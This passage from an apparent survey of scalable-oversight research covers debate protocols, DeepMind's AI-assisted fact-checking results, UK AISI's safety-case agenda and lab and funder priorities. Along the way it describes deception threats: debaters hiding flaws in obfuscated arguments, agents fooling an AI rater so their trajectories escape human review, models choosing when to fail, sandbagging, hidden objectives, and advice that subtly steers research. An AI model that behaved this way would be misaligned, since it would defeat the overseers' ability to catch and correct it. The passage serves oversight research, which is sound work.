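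The team's theoretical work addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw among many hard subproblems, as in OpenAI's physics debates. Long agentic jobs could make this problem worse, because an agent that defends a conclusion with several hundred steps would have plenty of room for such an argument. In DeepMind's prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for every claim instead of choosing one to attack, and the dishonest debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. Shah and Farquhar say that the dishonest debater cannot do this, because the obfuscation hides the flaw from both sides. The protocol is still mostly a theoretical result.

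### Checking facts with an AI assistant

DeepMind has also studied human judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and an AI rater could check facts better together than either could alone, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users that careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Sophie Bridgers said that fact-checking is already hard for people and that its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than judgements of preference or quality. The researchers checked single sentences instead of whole responses because good labels were easier to collect, so the availability of an answer key determined the form of the task, as it had for QuALITY.

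The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

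The researchers then used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, so using the human verdicts there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but it may be a little smaller on new sentences because the researchers chose the threshold using the same ones.

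This method does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would check. Even if people had rated the other 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Confident mistakes are a bigger problem when the system under review is trying to deceive. Anthropic's researchers warn in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where the monitored system misbehaves. If an agent learned to fool the AI rater, the rater would be confident about the agent's trajectories, and no person would check them.

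Jain and colleagues next showed people different amounts of the AI rater's work, in nine versions with a separate group of raters for each. The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What the raters saw | When the AI's own verdict was right | When the AI's own verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
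| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them, so their accuracy rose on some sentences and fell on others. Only the quotations, shown with the search results, raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This is weak evidence because it was the best result of nine comparisons.

The quotations also seemed to help in a further round, where combined accuracy was 91.3% when people who had them judged the difficult sentences and 89.3% when unassisted people did. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some raters were more practised. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer helped (p = 0.647). Combining people with the AI gave 90.3% in that round, apparently without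 any assistance. Practice may explain a good part of the earlier two-point gain. The evidence for giving people the cases on which the AI is unsure is stronger than the evidence for any particular form of help.

One of the nine versions imitated a single-turn debate. Raters saw two complete reports, one for and one against the sentence's accuracy, and did no better than raters without help. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much to read as in any other version. The raters could also search the web. The result fits what the reading-comprehension experiments had suggested, that debate helps less when the judge can look at the material, but the other explanations are just as plausible.

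Experiments on reviewers of agents' work should measure unassisted reviewers again at the end, because improvement seen with an AI critic could come from practice. DeepMind learned this from work in which several hundred raters per round judged single sentences. Doing the same with agents' long trajectories would cost far more.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its research agenda in May 2025. The team wants to reduce the risk from AI systems that autonomously pursue a course of action leading to serious harm, outside human control. Although this risk concerns agents, the team started with the problem of getting AI systems to answer questions honestly.

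It gives several reasons. A deceptive system could hide information that its overseers need. Honesty is easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action might cause harm. This last reason is probably the best any institution has given for starting with questions, since it explains how a method tested on answers could help with actions. But it works only if the system knows what the action will do and someone thinks to ask. The team itself points out that an AI researcher could be honest but wrong.

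The team organises its work around safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. For a system trained through debate, the developer would have to defend four claims: that training taught the debaters to play well, that correct answers are rewarded when the debaters play well, that the system behaves similarly once deployed, and that being right most of the time is enough.

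Question-answering experiments can test whether training works and whether the game rewards correct answers. With agents, it is much harder to defend the claim that being right most of the time is enough. If a system gives one dishonest answer per thousand on average, and its failures are random, about 63% of research projects that need a thousand answers will contain at least one dishonest answer. UK AISI adds that the worst case for safety is a system that can choose when to fail.

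Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk he gave while on the team, described a subtler failure. A model that advises people throughout a research project might give responses that are each reasonable on their own but together steer them away from a line of research or set up later flaws in their code. A judge who grades one answer at a time would miss this, however accurate. Catching it requires long sequences, but a first experiment could use a long series of questions and answers without tools.

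UK AISI also has doubts about sandwiching. It thinks sandwiching can provide evidence that a method works where people can check the results, but tasks that people can oversee easily may be unusually favourable to alignment methods and may hide how those methods fail. It suggests either checking the individual assumptions in a safety case or having one team use limited computing power to train a model to misbehave, then having another team apply the alignment method without knowing what the first team did. The second test measures how much of the bad behaviour remains, so it does not require a correct answer to a superhuman problem.

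In 2025 the institute also launched a fund, the Alignment Project, whose research topics go further towards agents. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and to design systems that don't attempt them. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the institute asks for benchmarks that cover the broad range of work people will give AI systems, including tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions", such as research advice.

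It also asks for benchmarks in which the judge does not see all of an agent's actions, citing the hidden-story debates of Michael and colleagues as a model. Such benchmarks would carry the information asymmetry in those debates over to agents almost unchanged. They would represent an overseer with incomplete records fairly well, but would poorly represent a reviewer who can open any file and has no time to read them all.

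Another request is for problems that resemble future alignment problems and where larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. If scores on a benchmark rise with every new model, a higher score is weak evidence that an oversight method helped. UK AISI similarly wants scores on the benchmark for research advice not to follow the general progress that comes from more computing power and from training on checkable tasks. Building it will require expert verdicts on research advice, which are slow and expensive to collect.

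UK AISI is also still asking for question-answering experiments. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that published debate experiments have used protocols close to the original one. The institute asks researchers to try newer protocols, in which debaters state probabilities, on existing question sets such as GPQA. It also wants small test settings, because oversight methods often need very large models before they show any effect, which slows research.

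The institute is interested in training without labels for long tasks, where feedback can come late. An adviser on experimental design, for example, gets feedback only after someone has run the experiment. One approach is to reward a model for giving answers that agree with one another. This works well on short problems, where a question has obvious variants, such as the same claim stated in reverse. It may not carry over to longer work, where the model has to identify which other questions bear on its answer, and researchers don't yet know whether checking a limited number of them is enough.

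UK AISI warns readers not to take the amount of detail in these lists as a sign of importance. It says many of the topics concern scalable oversight and debate mainly because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. Its recent work is more critical of debate. At the London workshop, Konstantinos Voudouris of the institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. Voudouris's *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias its members share. In the same period, Bowkis and colleagues studied the errors of automated researchers, and others at the institute worked with DeepMind on monitoring deployed AI systems. The institute seems to be adding work on agents while continuing its work on question answering.

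### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 2025 recommendations describe oversight without mentioning the form of the task. The company's researchers list three ways supervision can fail at the limits of human knowledge. The signal can become noisy because experts disagree, contain systematic errors, or become too expensive to collect. They consider systematic errors the hardest case. They ask for testbeds that start with a student model and a known true reward R*, where researchers can try to use the model's own abilities to make a flawed reward more accurate.

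The true reward, R*, could be the correctness of an answer or a careful grade for a whole trajectory. An experimenter could build such a testbed for the room-booking agent by treating the engineers' full review as R* and the two simplest tests as the flawed reward. Anthropic's definition is therefore no reason to prefer questions to agentic tasks, except that R* is easier to obtain for questions.

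The recommendations also include easy-to-hard generalisation, in which developers train a model only on tasks that people can grade reliably and then measure how well it does on harder ones. Experiments so far have used subjects such as mathematics. It would be worth trying the same with agents, training them on ten-minute jobs and testing them on jobs of several hours, since people can grade short jobs most reliably.

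These recommendations are weaker evidence of Anthropic's own plans. The researchers call them a "tasting menu" and say they would like others to work on many of the directions because Anthropic lacks the capacity. The company's experiments with automated researchers better show what it chooses to do. Agents did the research in those experiments, but the model under supervision was answering questions. At least in this line of work, Anthropic has so far used agents more as researchers than as the models being supervised.

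OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). OpenAI's best-known oversight experiment is older and concerned short pieces of code. Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI's model CriticGPT criticised code better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

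OpenAI's more recent publications, such as its benchmark audits and its estimates of how often its researchers' agents succeed, are mostly about agents. Those estimates rely on an AI classifier, so OpenAI already regularly uses AI to judge agentic work. An agentic oversight experiment would measure things like the classifier's accuracy on long sessions.

### Funders and smaller groups

The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant, roughly £450,000, is several times the cost of the critic experiment on patches and whole trajectories outlined earlier, which came to less than $100,000. A funded group could therefore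 afford a sound comparison on software tasks, though not on open-ended research.

The total does not show how much money went to oversight, because the fund also supports learning theory, interpretability and work on containing AI systems that misbehave. Researchers planning an agentic experiment now can no longer apply. UK AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

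Some smaller groups are instead working on how to judge a model's behaviour across many situations. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Transluce trains specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data. Some of these agents learn which situations make a model fail, and a tool called Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete rubric. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training assistants that could tell people, for example, which important situations a model deliberately underperforms in, or whether it has an objective it would not admit to.

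Laboratories, institutes and funders have moved on from judging single answers, but they haven't settled on judging trajectories either. Whether a model has a hidden objective, for example, is a yes-or-no question that may take thousands of trajectories to answer. Researchers know the correct answer only if they trained the objective into the model themselves. The judge in this work is another trained AI system, so people still need a way to check its reports, and debate might be one.

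Palaestra Research, where Elasky and colleagues work, has the plan that most directly concerns debate about agents' work. Its next steps include work on coding agents' trajectories.

### Has anyone argued for dropping question experiments?

None of these bodies proposes to stop question-answering experiments. UK AISI is asking for more of them alongside its new benchmarks, Palaestra treats them as the foundation for agentic experiments, and DeepMind's published experiment on debate training used question answering.

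A more radical objection came from a reader of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which Samuel Albanie said the team had published partly to expose it to criticism (AXRP interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, 2025). In a comment on the plan's Alignment Forum announcement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety*, the reader doubted whether the success of debate "is really an empirical question". Even if refuting a lie turned out to be easier than lying for current systems, the reader would not expect that to hold for superintelligent ones.

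If this is right, experiments with today's agents would be no more informative than experiments with short stories, so the argument does not support moving from short stories to agents. It also goes too far, because experiments on current systems can show that a protocol already fails, as several have, even though they cannot show that debate will work on much stronger systems. UK AISI would presumably reply by pointing to its safety cases, which use theory to argue that a method scales and experiments to test the assumptions. The same reader asked how amplified oversight would make agents safe in practice, which the published debate experiments have not yet shown.

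The table sets out each body's work and its stated reasons. The divisions are rough, since some projects involve both questions and agents.

| Body | Questions | Agents | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Debate training on mathematics; people checking facts with AI help | Monitors for internal agents; MONA, so far on tiny tasks | Developers might soon need monitoring; good incentives from weak overseers could help align superhuman systems |
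| UK AI Security Institute | Theory of debate; newer protocols on sets such as GPQA | Studies of research agents' errors; benchmarks with some actions hidden from the judge | Honesty is necessary for safety and easier to define; AI systems will do much of the research on AI |
| Anthropic | Testbeds with a flawed reward; training strong models on weak labels | Agents as researchers on problems with a score; monitoring, as a recommended direction | Supervision becomes noisy, wrong or expensive at the limits of human knowledge; measuring agents' progress needs a reliable score |
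| OpenAI | Earlier work on AI critics of short code; £5.6 million for the Alignment Project | Audits of software benchmarks; success rates of its researchers' agents | Faulty tests no longer measured coding ability |
| Alignment Project | Grants for scalable oversight, including debate | Grants for work on containing systems that act harmfully | Advanced AI should remain safe, secure and under human control |
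| Palaestra Research | Debate on contest programs and grid puzzles | Debate on coding agents' trajectories, as a next step | Researchers have to know that the verdicts are right before moving to harder tasks |
| Transluce and Steinhardt | Questions about a model's overall behaviour | AI systems that investigate other AI systems | AI behaviour is becoming too complex for people to check unaided |
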